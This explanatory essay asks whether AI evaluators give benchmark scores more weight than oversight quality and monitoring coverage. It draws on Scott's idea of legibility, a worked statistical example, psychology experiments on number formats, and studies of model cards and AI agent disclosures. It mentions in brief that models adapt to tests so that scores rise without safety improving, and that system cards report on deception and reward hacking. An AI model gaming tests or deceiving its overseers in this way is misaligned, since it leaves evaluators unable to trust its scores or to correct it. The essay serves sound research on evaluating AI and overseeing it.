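# Legibility bias in deciding which AI risks are scrutinised

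## What legibility bias would be, and how to detect it

Legibility bias is a suspected tendency to give a property of an AI system more weight or scrutiny than its importance and the quality of the evidence justify, because the property is easy to assess. Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system sort referral letters by urgency. The vendor reports that the system sorted 94.37% of test letters correctly, and promises that clinical staff will monitor it and step in where necessary. The hospital's reviewer can compare the score with a rival product's in a minute. To learn whether the monitoring would work, the reviewer would have to find out who watches the system, how many letters each person checks in an hour, and what happens when a tired clerk disagrees with it.

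The score is also incomplete, since plain accuracy counts a missed emergency and a needless alarm as the same mistake. Reporting it to two decimal places doesn't help the reviewer decide which is worse. But the reviewer at least knows what the vendor counted, whereas all they know about the monitoring is that somebody wrote a paragraph about it.

A legible property of an AI system is one that an evaluator can assess quickly and compare across systems, such as a benchmark score. Hard-to-read properties take access, time or judgement to assess. The hospital's paragraph touches on two of them. Oversight adequacy is whether the people and tools supervising a system would notice and stop a harmful action in time. Monitoring coverage is the share of the system's activity that somebody watches, and how reliably they notice problems.

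A risk that is hard to measure may still be measurable. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a human reviewer exists on paper but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. It also lists ways to detect this, including the average review time per case, the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override the system. The hospital could add fifty dummy letters with the wrong priority to a week's pile. If staff caught thirty, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a standard error of about seven percentage points. That estimate is less precise than the 94.37% figure, but it gives far more information than the paragraph did.

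Evidence about AI systems reaches evaluators in a few standard forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its score is usually a proxy, something measured in place of the thing that matters. A model card is a short public document describing a model's training, uses, test results and limits; the longer version for a frontier model (one of the most capable) or a product is often called a system card. An audit is an independent assessment of a system against stated expectations, meant to hold someone to account. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for defeaters, specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a step of the argument. A safety case for the hospital would probably have to include the claim that staff will catch dangerous mistakes, and a reviewer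 could then ask what supports it, a question that has no obvious place in a benchmark table.

### Where the word comes from

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described legibility as a central problem of statecraft. Premodern officials knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings or even identities. States responded with permanent surnames, standard weights and measures, and land registers, which let central officials record and compare what only locals had understood before.

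Scott's model case is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials there came to see a forest more or less as one number, the timber revenue it could yield in a year. The number left out fodder, fruit, medicinal bark and nearly everything else villagers took from the woods. Foresters then replanted the woods to suit the accounting, with a single species of uniform age in straight rows. In an essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott says these plantations produced steady, cheap yields for nearly a century, then declined steeply once they had used up the soil the old forest had built.

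In Scott's account, measurement changes the thing measured. The same essay describes the French tax on windows and doors, which let an assessor estimate the size of a house by walking round it. Peasants responded by building houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. Similarly, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that AI developers and models adapt to the tests, so scores can rise without the systems becoming safer. This is a defect in the score, which is a different problem from legibility bias. The hospital's 94.37% could be accurate and still draw attention away from the monitoring.

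The word "legibility" has a narrower use in judging AI evaluation than in Scott's work on states with the power to rebuild what they measured. An outside evaluator of an AI system often has less power than the company under evaluation and sees only what that company chooses to show. The worry is that evaluators will read what is already easy to read and neglect the rest. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* uses the word differently, to separate safety problems that company leaders and policymakers understand from those they do not. Scott did not oppose all simplification and thought modern welfare depended on it. AI evaluation needs it too, since a reviewer with forty products to compare can hardly do without comparable numbers.

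### Four stages at which a property can drop out

A hard-to-read property can be lost at documentation, examination, weighting or decision. At the hospital, documentation would fail if the vendor never wrote down how many letters staff will check. Examination would fail if the vendor wrote it down but nobody tested it. Weighting would fail if the reviewer tested it with dummy letters and found that staff catch 60%, but still let the accuracy score dominate the overall judgement. Even if the reviewer weighed everything sensibly, the property would have no effect on the decision if the board's approval rule had a threshold for accuracy and none for oversight.

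Evaluators wave a property through when they accept it without an examination that could have led them to refuse it. Even a thorough site visit would not count as such an examination if it took place after the hospital had signed the contract and switched off the old process.

Evidence about one stage does not prove bias at another. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) counted which parts of an AI system existing ethics measures assess. The model itself was a target of 57.3% of the measures and its output of 42.6%, against 25.4% for the interaction between users and outputs. (One measure can have several targets.) This is evidence about which measures are available, not about how regulators weigh the results. A regulator could put great weight on the few interaction measures there are. The focus on models and outputs is also not uniform. Among measures of trust, 96.4% target the interaction with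 users, so researchers evidently can measure what happens between people and systems when the subject requires it.

The same care applies to a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Gasser and colleagues cite its finding that far more resources and attention go to assessing systems before release than to their performance afterwards, and that methods for monitoring deployed systems remain immature. This is also an imbalance in what gets examined. It could result from neglect, or from the fact that monitoring a deployed system is harder than running a test.

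Kasneci and Kasneci do address decisions, claiming that benchmark scores can become "de facto deployment justifications". But their paper is a perspective piece and doesn't estimate how often this happens. Testing the claim would mean checking real approvals for cases where a bad answer about oversight could have stopped a deployment but nobody asked the question.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because good documentation can exist without any examination. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that auditors with restricted access may be able to confirm what a policy intends but not whether it works. A model card that omits oversight is also little evidence of what a regulator has examined if the regulator has read the full file in private. To show bias in weighting, researchers need to hold the information fixed and change only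 its form, as psychologists did in the experiments that found people favouring numbers. Those experiments did not study documentation or examination.

### Explanations that compete with bias

Even if an evaluator clearly spent more effort on the legible properties, the reason could be secrecy, law, cost or good statistical judgement rather than legibility bias. Each of these leaves somewhat different evidence.

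Commercial secrecy is a serious alternative explanation for gaps in what companies disclose. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential. They propose giving independent auditors deep access under secure conditions, including to governance records and staff interviews, much as companies already give financial auditors access to their accounts. If secrecy causes a gap, the gap should appear in public documents and close once an evaluator has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy should also hide easily read facts, such as the computing power used in training, as readily as hard-to-read ones. It justifies some omissions better than others. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* treats some of the governance information that auditors need as a low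 security risk, since much of it is public or nearly so. A company has stronger grounds for guarding its model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, than for refusing to say how many people review its alerts.

Legal duties alone can create a tilt. Under *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, providers of high-risk AI systems must declare accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use. Under *Article 13*, the same instructions must set out the human oversight measures. Providers must therefore report a measured level of accuracy but need only describe oversight, and a vendor who followed the wording closely could produce exactly the file that the hospital reviewer has. Any bias would then lie with the legislators. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the duties start on 2 December 2027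 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Companies may be preparing for these duties in 2026, but the duties do not yet apply, which limits how much of the tilt they can explain.

Cost could also explain why evaluators neglect hard-to-read properties. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on what the company provides to audits that could rule out significant deception by it. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, so failing to reach them isn't evidence of bias. A benchmark result is also useful to every buyer of a product, whereas the hospital's monitoring exists only in that hospital, which has to pay for the whole test. But if cost is the explanation, evaluators should examine hard-to-read properties when doing so is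 cheap. Review times and override rates are often already in a system's logs, and when they are, cost doesn't explain why an evaluator never asked for them.

The last alternative, rational discounting of noisy evidence, is the hardest to tell apart from bias. Evidence about oversight is often poor, and a sensible person gives poor evidence less weight. An evaluator who does this looks the same from outside as a biased one, since both rely heavily on the score and lightly on the paragraph, but a little arithmetic can distinguish them.

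### Weight and scrutiny: an illustration

The numbers here are invented. Let B be a system's true test performance and O the true quality of its oversight, both measured from the average system, with higher values better. Harm falls by 1 for each unit of B and by 3 for each unit of O:

harm = constant − B − 3O

Before reading the file, the reviewer knows only that systems vary on each property with a standard deviation of 1. The file gives a reading of each property, equal to the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 for B and 2 for O. For simplicity, B, O and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed.

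How much of a reading should the reviewer believe? Readings differ between systems partly because the systems differ and partly because of noise, and the believable share is the part that comes from real differences. Statisticians call this share the shrinkage factor:

shrinkage factor = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance)

Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the factor is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for B and 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2 for O. A test reading one unit above average supports an estimate 0.8 above average, while an equally high oversight reading supports an estimate only 0.2 above average. The test reading lowers estimated harm by 0.8, and the oversight reading lowers it by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The reviewer is therefore right to adjust the harm estimate less for the oversight reading, even though oversight matters three times as much.

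Most of the remaining uncertainty about harm, however, comes from oversight. After a reading, the variance left in a property is its prior variance times one minus the shrinkage factor, which gives 0.2 for B and 0.8 for O. Multiplying each by the square of the property's weight gives its contribution to the variance in harm: 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 from test performance and 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 from oversight.

| | Test performance (B) | Oversight quality (O) |
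|---|---|---|
| Weight in harm | 1 | 3 |
| Prior variance | 1 | 1 |
| Noise variance of the reading | 0.25 | 4 |
| Shrinkage factor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance left in the property | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Variance left in harm | 0.2 | 7.2 |

About 97% of the remaining uncertainty about harm comes from oversight. More benchmarking can reduce the variance by at most 0.2. A second independent look at oversight, just as noisy as the first, would cut oversight's contribution from 7.2 to 6.0, while a second run of the test would cut the other contribution from 0.2 to about 0.11. The look at oversight removes 13.5 times as much variance. On these numbers, if the aim is to reduce variance, cost justifies choosing another test run only if a look at oversight costs more than 13.5 times as much.

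Forgetting the 7.2 affects the decision. Suppose both readings are one unit above average, so the best estimate of harm is 1.4 below that of an average system. Counting all the remaining uncertainty, there is still roughly a 30% chance that the system is more harmful than average. A reviewer who used the same estimate but counted only the uncertainty in the test score would put that chance at about 0.1%.

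People can reasonably dispute oversight's weight of 3 in a real case, but with the other numbers unchanged, oversight remains the larger source of uncertainty as long as its weight is above 0.5, half that of test performance. The result also changes little if vendors with good test results tend to have good oversight. With a correlation of 0.5, oversight's own contribution falls only from 7.2 to 6.0. An evaluator who defends ignoring oversight must argue that it hardly affects harm, or that no affordable examination would reveal anything about it. In the latter case, the uncertainty remains and should be considered in the decision, perhaps as a reason for a small trial before full deployment.

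The hospital's paragraph may be worse than a noisy reading. If every vendor would write the same promise whatever its staff did, the promise carries no information, the shrinkage factor is zero, and oversight contributes its full prior variance of 9. The reviewer should then give the paragraph no weight and send someone to watch the clerks. Poor evidence justifies both giving the reading less weight and investigating the property more, so an evaluator is wrong to cite the noise as a reason to look no further.

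## Experiments on choosing between numbers and words

Psychologists have tested whether people give a fact more weight when it appears as a number. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments, eight in the main paper with 9,303 participants and thirteen in a supplement with 13,936. The researchers preregistered all 21, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. By their count, people in 20 of the experiments shifted towards whichever option was better on the attribute presented as a number, an effect they call quantification fixation. The result of one of the 20, a field test, fell just short of statistical significance. The remaining experiment tested a possible explanation.

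### The same facts in two formats

In one experiment, 2,000 people imagined being managers deciding which of two software engineers to promote. Engineer A had a 95% likelihood of advancing through the ranks and a 70% likelihood of staying with the company. Engineer B's likelihoods were 80% and 90%, respectively. Participants therefore had to decide whether advancement or retention mattered more.

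The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see these facts in one of four formats. One group saw advancement in numbers and retention in words, so A was "95%" and "likely" while B was "80%" and "highly likely". Another saw advancement in words and retention in numbers, a third saw both in numbers, and a fourth saw both in words. The researchers also told participants what number each phrase stood for ("Almost certain = 95%").

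When only advancement was given in numbers, 44.2% chose A, compared with 21.8% when only retention was. At least a fifth of people would therefore have promoted a different engineer if the other attribute had been in numbers instead, although most might have chosen the same one either way. In between were the groups that saw both attributes in numbers (27.9%) or both in words (32.7%), a difference that could easily be chance. People's choices moved when one attribute had numbers and the other didn't, not simply because they were reading numbers.

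Translating the phrases into percentages also addresses the rival explanation that people sensibly discount noisy evidence. "Likely" is normally vaguer than 70%, but here it meant exactly 70%, and people still gave it less weight.

The other experiments vary the decision and the non-numerical format, which is sometimes a row of icons, a letter grade or a bar graph. In each row of the table, the two percentages are the shares of people who chose the same option.

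| Decision | Option | Chosen when its stronger attribute was the number | Chosen when its weaker attribute was the number | Shift, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a hotel | Better rated, more expensive | 51.6% | 33.0% | 18.6 |
| Hiring a summer intern | Better at management, worse at calculus | 83.8% | 68.9% | 14.9 |
| Promoting an engineer | Likelier to advance, likelier to leave | 44.2% | 21.8% | 22.4 |
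| Hiring a worker for a bonus | Better maths score, worse angles score | 66.5% | 54.5% | 12.0 |
| Funding a public park | More benefit, less efficient | 85.6% | 58.0% | 27.6 |
| Buying a used car | Better condition, less safe | 62.8% | 23.6% | 39.2 |

The car choice is the closest to a safety review and showed the largest shift. Most people took the less safe car when its condition score was a number and its safety score was a bar graph, but fewer than a quarter took it when the formats were swapped. For the park choice, the shift was still 27.6 points when the researchers added tick marks to the bar graphs and made everyone look at the choice for at least ten seconds.

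In the experiment on hiring for a bonus, participants chose between real online workers and earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. They saw the workers' scores on two other games, the Math Game and one about judging angles. The maths score was the better guide to trivia performance. People who saw it as a number earned 28 cents on average, against 26 cents for those who saw the angles score as a number. So the format cost some participants money, but only because the less informative score was the one shown as a number. Similarly, a reviewer who gives too much weight to benchmark scores would do little harm if the benchmark happened to measure what matters most.

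### Why numbers might get more weight

Chang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easily people can use information to judge differences and how easy doing so feels. People can easily subtract 80 from 95. Comparing "almost certain" with "a very good chance" takes an extra step, even with a translation available, and people may give less weight to a difference when they have no feel for its size.

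If that is right, numbers should lose their advantage when they are hard to compare. The researchers tested this by asking 2,000 people to choose between two park projects. One project scored 75 out of 100 for benefit and 25 for efficiency, and the other scored the reverse. Half the participants saw these numbers for one attribute and a bar graph for the other. The rest saw the numbers as the equivalent fractions 51/68 and 23/92.

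With round numbers, 84.1% chose the higher-benefit project when benefit was given as a number and 75.0% when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the shares were 72.7% and 78.4%. Chang and colleagues describe this as a weakening of the effect, but on these shares the nine-point shift towards the numbered attribute became a shift of nearly six points away from it, which is somewhat more than chance would usually produce. In a repeat of the experiment with different scores, the awkward fractions had a milder effect, cutting the shift towards the numbered attribute from about 34 points to about 25. Ease of comparison therefore seems to matter, but the size of its effect is much less certain.

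The evidence on comfort with numbers comes from a nationally representative sample of 602 American adults, who chose which of two charities would receive a real dollar. One charity had better finances and the other a better culture. The charity with better finances got 56.0% of the donations when the finance score was a number and 25.9% when the culture score was a number. The researchers then asked people to rate their comfort with numbers on a six-point scale and gave them a short test of numerical skill. The gap was about ten percentage points wider for each extra point of comfort, but test performance made no detectable difference. Comfort was not randomly assigned, so some related trait could be responsible, but the result does not support the idea that being good with numbers protects people from overweighting them.

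*Supplementary Materials for "Does counting change what counts?"* reports that the team also asked participants how easy each kind of information was to use, and they found the numbers easier. Adjusting statistically for this difference reduced the effect of format by only about 14% in one experiment and 18% in another. Three survey questions are a crude measure of ease, so ease could explain more of the effect than this, but other causes are probably involved too, as Chang and colleagues say. They suggest testing whether people find numbers more trustworthy.

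The researchers did test some other explanations for the effect. People might take a number as a hint that somebody thought the attribute important enough to measure. In one experiment, 72.4% of participants said cost mattered more than travel time in choosing a restaurant when they expected to see cost as a number, and 76.4% said so when they expected to see travel time as a number. If participants had taken numbers as a hint of importance, the first figure should have been higher than the second. However, the test could not rule out a shift smaller than about ten points. People might also think of numbers as more precise, but the effect was just as large when the researchers replaced a price of $35 with a range of $25 to $45. If this result also applies to AI benchmarks, printing a margin of error beside a score may do little to reduce the weight that readers give it.

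### Judging one option at a time

Most of these experiments asked people to choose between two options, but a regulator or a hospital often has a single system to approve or reject. One supplementary experiment tested this kind of decision by showing a thousand people one hotel each and asking whether they would book it. Some saw Hotel Luxe, which had five stars and cost $400 a night, and others saw Hotel Milton, which had three stars and cost $100. When the rating was a number and the price a row of cash symbols, 72.4% booked Luxe, but only 40.2% did when the price was the number. The format made no clear difference for Milton, which 49.6% booked with a numerical rating and 45.4% with a numerical price. If people favoured the numbered attribute, more of them should have booked Milton when its low price was the number.

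So the evidence that format matters for a lone option comes from only one of the two hotels. The result may also have a simpler explanation. People know what $400 means to their bank account, and four cash symbols out of five are easier to dismiss.

An older theory suggests that numbers can carry very little weight when people judge one option alone. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. According to Read the Sequences' *Evaluability (and Cheap Holiday Shopping)*, students offered these average prices:

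| | 10,000 entries, like new | 20,000 entries, torn cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $19 | $27 |
| Students who saw only one | $24 | $20 |

Hsee's explanation is that hardly anyone knows whether 20,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students who see only one dictionary therefore rely on the cover, which matters less to students who see both and can tell that one has twice as many entries. Under the more general evaluability hypothesis, an attribute that is hard to judge on its own has less influence when people see one option than when they compare several. The $4 gap between the students who saw only one dictionary could be chance (p = 0.1), but the evidence for the reversal between the two ways of judging is much stronger (p < 0.001).

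In the dictionary experiment, the attribute that people struggled to use was a number. That seems to be common. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* notes that the attributes people find easy to judge alone are often qualitative, and that those needing a comparison are almost always quantitative. But a number isn't always hard to judge alone. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes another of Hsee's experiments, in which students set salaries for two programmers. One had written 70 programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, and the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. When students judged the two side by side, they gave the experienced programmer $33,200 and the other $31,200. When they judged each alone, they gave the experienced one $26,800 and the other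 $32,700. Both attributes were numbers, but the students had grade averages of their own and knew what a 3.0 meant.

On this account, a number becomes usable when people know what counts as high or low. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate an applicant's potential from 0 to 10, based on her score on an unfamiliar exam. Among students given no further information, the average rating rose only from 5.13 for a score of 1,100 to 5.84 for a score of 1,400. Among those who knew that 1,100 was the worst score and 1,400 the best, it rose from 3.04 to 8.30.

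*The evaluability bias in charitable giving* extends the idea by defining evaluability bias as weighting attributes by how easy they are to evaluate, rather than by how relevant people would consider them on reflection. This definition is close to the weighting part of legibility bias, and it allows an attribute to be easy to evaluate without being numerical.

### One AI system or several

Suppose a reviewer is deciding whether to approve a single AI system, and its developer reports a score of 71 on a safety test the reviewer has never heard of. If Hsee's hypothesis is right, the score should hardly influence the reviewer, who has no idea whether 71 is good. Attributes the reviewer can judge without a comparison should have more influence, and Hsee and colleagues point out that yes-or-no attributes are often of this kind. Whether a human supervises the system is a yes-or-no attribute, so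 the reviewer might give it a lot of weight without learning anything about whether the supervision is adequate.

Chang and colleagues' account suggests that the number would get extra weight even here. Their hotel experiment doesn't test this prediction against Hsee's, because participants knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, which is the information that, according to Hsee, makes a number usable. The two theories' predictions differ most for a lone system with an unfamiliar score. If the developer adds that rival systems score between 40 and 75, the difference mostly disappears, since both theories then imply that the 71 will count.

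Both theories imply that benchmark scores will influence a reviewer more when several systems are compared side by side than when one is judged alone. They differ on how information about oversight will fare. Under Hsee's hypothesis, comparison helps with anything that is hard to judge in isolation, including descriptions in words. A reviewer who reads that one vendor's staff check 40 letters an hour and another's check 400 learns something about both, even if neither figure meant much alone. Chang and colleagues would expect a description in words to remain at a disadvantage beside a number, and their side-by-side experiments support this. Both theories lead to much the same practical advice, which is to have vendors report the same facts about oversight in the same units.

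Comparison can also make small differences look bigger than they are. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) found that people who compare two outcomes side by side overestimate how much a difference in quantity will matter to someone who experiences only one of them. Anvari and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated two of the experiments in 2021, but they did reproduce this finding in a scenario where authors sold 80, 160 or 240 copies of a book. A reviewer choosing between accuracies of 94.37% and 94.91% may be making the same mistake, since the hospital will use only one of the systems.

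Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two dinnerware sets valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. If reviewers judge safety reports in the same way, a developer that runs more tests and reports a few failures could look worse than one that runs fewer tests and passes them all. Seeing both reports together should correct the error, as it did for the dinnerware.

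### Whether AI evaluators would do the same

None of these experiments was designed to test people who assess AI risk, such as auditors, regulators or safety reviewers, and none tested AI models as judges. Chang and colleagues recruited mostly online workers, typically paying them 32 cents for a two-minute survey, along with visitors to university and shopfront laboratories, a panel of American adults and some social media users. Hsee's participants were students. The stakes were also low. Most of the choices were hypothetical, and the real ones involved a bonus of at most 40 cents, a one-dollar donation or a vote on where to send $1,000. The vote, a field test, drew 236 people instead of the intended 1,000. Votes shifted by 12.7 points (p = 0.065), about as much as choices did in the experiment on hiring for a bonus.

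It is unclear whether expertise would strengthen or weaken the effect. For Hsee, evaluability depends on what the evaluator knows, so someone who has read fifty reports on the same benchmark can judge a score without seeing a rival's. An experienced reviewer should therefore be less prone to preference reversals like those in the dictionary experiment. But knowing the benchmark doesn't help a reviewer judge oversight. That would take similar experience with tests of oversight, which few people can have if vendors seldom run them. The finding about comfort with numbers also suggests a larger effect among experts, since people who review AI systems for a living are presumably more at ease with numbers than the average American adult. However, professional reviewers have weeks instead of two minutes and often have to defend their reasoning to someone, which may reduce the effect in ways that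 a ten-second delay cannot test.

The subject matter could also make a difference. Chang and colleagues suspect that people may avoid numbers in decisions where quantifying something feels distasteful, such as moral trade-offs. A reviewer weighing a small chance of many deaths might avoid the numbers for this reason and give too much weight to a vivid description. That would still distort the decision, but not in favour of the legible property.

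The basic effect is unlikely to be a fluke, because the samples are large, the researchers preregistered their analyses, and the effect appeared with words, icons, grades and graphs. However, all 21 experiments come from one team. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) examined repeat studies across the social and behavioural sciences and found that about half succeeded, with a typical effect size of 0.10, against 0.25 in the originals (as correlations). Shifts of 12 to 39 points could shrink a good deal and still matter. Hsee's line of work has had more outside scrutiny. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023) repeated the 1998 studies in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations* and described the replication as mostly successful.

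The missing experiment on AI evaluators would not be difficult to run. Researchers could show safety reviewers two systems, one that resists misuse better and one whose overseers catch more planted errors, and randomly choose which result appears as a number and which as a phrase with a stated meaning. As in the promotion experiment, a group that saw both results as numbers would show which system reviewers prefer when the format favours neither. Adding reviewers who see only one system would test the case where the two theories disagree. Even then, the experiment would measure only how reviewers weigh the results they are given, not whether they would have asked for the overseers' catch rate if nobody had supplied it.

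## What model cards and company disclosures leave out

Someone assessing a real AI system usually starts from whatever the developer chose to write down, unlike the participants in the experiments on numbers and words. Researchers have counted what developers disclose in several large samples and found a great deal of safety information missing. It is much less clear that developers leave it out because it is hard to read.

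### Model cards on Hugging Face

The usual baseline is *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024). It analysed the 32,111 model cards that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, hosted in October 2022. More than half of the site's 74,970 models had no card, but the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table gives the share of cards with each kind of section.

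| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues wrote software to classify the sections of the 32,111 cards, rather than reading them all. It stripped out tables, code, links and images, then searched each section's title and text for keywords. If a section mentioned CO2, for example, the software classed it as environmental impact. It categorised 89.51% of sections, which the researchers take as a sign that the method is reliable. But that figure measures coverage, and many of those sections could be in the wrong category. The evaluation figure is probably the least reliable, because developers often put test scores in tables, which the software removed. They also put them under headings such as "Training Results",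 which the researchers give as an example of a section about training.

Even so, evaluation sections were slightly rarer on these cards than limitations sections. Among the 100 most downloaded models, evaluation sections were more common, but only by 47 cards to 39. These figures are hard to explain if developers simply document whatever is easiest to read, because they would then publish test scores and leave out limitations.

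The 2.0% for environmental impact is even harder to explain by legibility bias, because a carbon footprint is a single number that anyone can compare across models. Carbon figures seldom appeared on a card unless software made them easy to produce. Of the 639 cards with an environmental section, 542 (84.8%) had text matching the templates of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. Only 97 of the other cards, about 0.3%, had such a section.

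Something similar may have happened with training sections. Liang and colleagues give "The following hyperparameters were used during training" as a typical sentence from these sections, and it also reads like a template. Training software already records hyperparameters, which are settings a developer chooses before training starts, but no software has a list of the ways a model might fail in a hospital. Training and environmental impact sections were also the only kinds becoming more common. The share of cards with a training section was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section was falling by about 0.3.

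A risk section also takes little effort to write if it is copied from another card. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined 450,000 Hugging Face cards from July 2024 and found that 14% mentioned risks, but 96% of those had the same text as other cards. Only 2,672 cards had distinct risk text, about one in 170 of those examined. Some of the copying may be legitimate, since a model adapted from another often inherits its faults. But a copied paragraph can't describe any fault that the adaptation introduced.

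According to Liang and colleagues, Hugging Face's own user research identified limitations and intended uses as the hardest sections of a model card to write. But a Hugging Face employee on the research team wrote detailed cards for 42 models in an average of 40 minutes each. Running new tests would take far more work, but the effort of writing is a poor excuse for the developer of a popular model to leave out limitations.

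### Two later samples

For *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read the cards of 500 sentiment analysis models, which classify text as positive, negative or neutral. They compared each card with the 39 items in Hugging Face's template. They found nothing about bias, risks and limitations on 96% of the cards, and nothing about unsuitable uses on 99%.

Technical information was also scarce. About 68% of the cards had nothing on the training data and 85% had nothing on the training procedure. In their summary, the researchers say that 80% of models lack training details and 74% lack evaluation details. The 80% is probably the share of training items that developers left blank. It can't be the share of cards with nothing on training, since about 41% gave at least some information about hyperparameters.

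In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards for a wider range of models and got very different results. More than 90% covered the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, but seldom in any depth. Only about 20% covered interpretability, the extent to which people can understand why a model produces its outputs. Mamirov and colleagues say safety-critical categories often fall below 50%, but interpretability is the only one for which they give a rate that low. The main problem with these cards was that they contained too little safety information to be useful.

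Kadasi and colleagues found risks missing from 96% of cards, while most cards in the study by Mamirov and colleagues at least mention safety. The strictness of the test explains some of the difference, since Mamirov and colleagues counted superficial mentions as present. The choice of models probably explains more. Kadasi and colleagues picked their 500 from 1,207 sentiment models, and the top 100 of the 1,207 received over 99.99% of the downloads. At least 400 of the 500 therefore had hardly any users, and their developers had little reason to write for an audience. Liang and colleagues had already found that limitations sections were more than twice as common among the most downloaded models.

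The best-resourced developers write far more. Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the documents for five frontier models from 2025. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 covered deception, biological risk and attempts by several outside organisations to provoke harmful behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the intended task. Both companies reported on these hard-to-read properties in detail. The companies with the most to document write about such properties most, which suggests that developers do not generally avoid documenting them.

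### What readers do with a card

Nearly all of the 100 cards describe the model's architecture, but none of these studies tested whether an elegant design sways evaluators. They counted what developers wrote, which doesn't show whether reviewers read the architecture section. To test the effect, researchers would have to give reviewers the same safety results with different descriptions of the architecture and compare their judgements.

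Among the 500 models that Kadasi and colleagues studied, popularity was more closely related to documentation than to quality. A model's rank by downloads had a correlation of 0.62 with its rank by card completeness, but never more than 0.27 with its rank by how well it performed, before any further training, on the researchers' own tests. The researchers point out that users may favour well-documented models, or developers may take more trouble over a card once a model is popular.

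Liang and others tried to separate these explanations by adding 42 cards, written by a colleague, to models that had sparse cards or none. They added the cards in two batches, a week apart, and compared weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models in the first batch, against 2.4% in the comparison group. They rose by 29.0% for the 16 models in the second batch, while the comparison group showed no significant change. The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but the holiday fell within three weeks of both batches. Even if the cards did increase downloads, the experiment doesn't show which part of them attracted people.

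Rao and colleagues built RiskRAG, a tool that drafts a fuller risk report from similar models' cards and records of real incidents, and ties each risk to particular uses. They then asked 115 developers, designers and media professionals to choose between two AI models for tasks in the media industry. People who had the fuller reports chose more cautiously and gave better arguments for their choices. Other teams should repeat the experiment, since these researchers were testing their own tool. But the result suggests that readers give weight to risks described in words if the description is specific enough to use, which a copied paragraph about possible bias rarely is.

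### Documentation of AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks, such as filling in forms on websites or updating a company's customer records, with limited human involvement. Oversight matters more for them than for most chatbots because they can do damage directly. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what was public about 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. They tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, 1,350 in all, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30.

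The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Eight fields for each agent concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of those 240 fields (56%) were empty. Assuming these 135 are among the 227, only 92 of the other 1,110 (about 8%) were empty.

Of the agents in the AI Agent Index, only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card for the agent itself. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute, because an agent's dangerous behaviour can come from the tools, memory and permissions that a developer adds to the model. According to the index's *Further Details*, a summary on the project's website, 13 of the agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and of those 13 only these four have any published safety evaluation of the agent.

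Developers had published capability benchmark results for nine of the 30 agents and internal safety results for five. Three agents had documented third-party testing. The transparency gap that Staufer and colleagues describe between capability and safety is therefore real but modest. For most of the agents, developers had published neither capability nor safety results.

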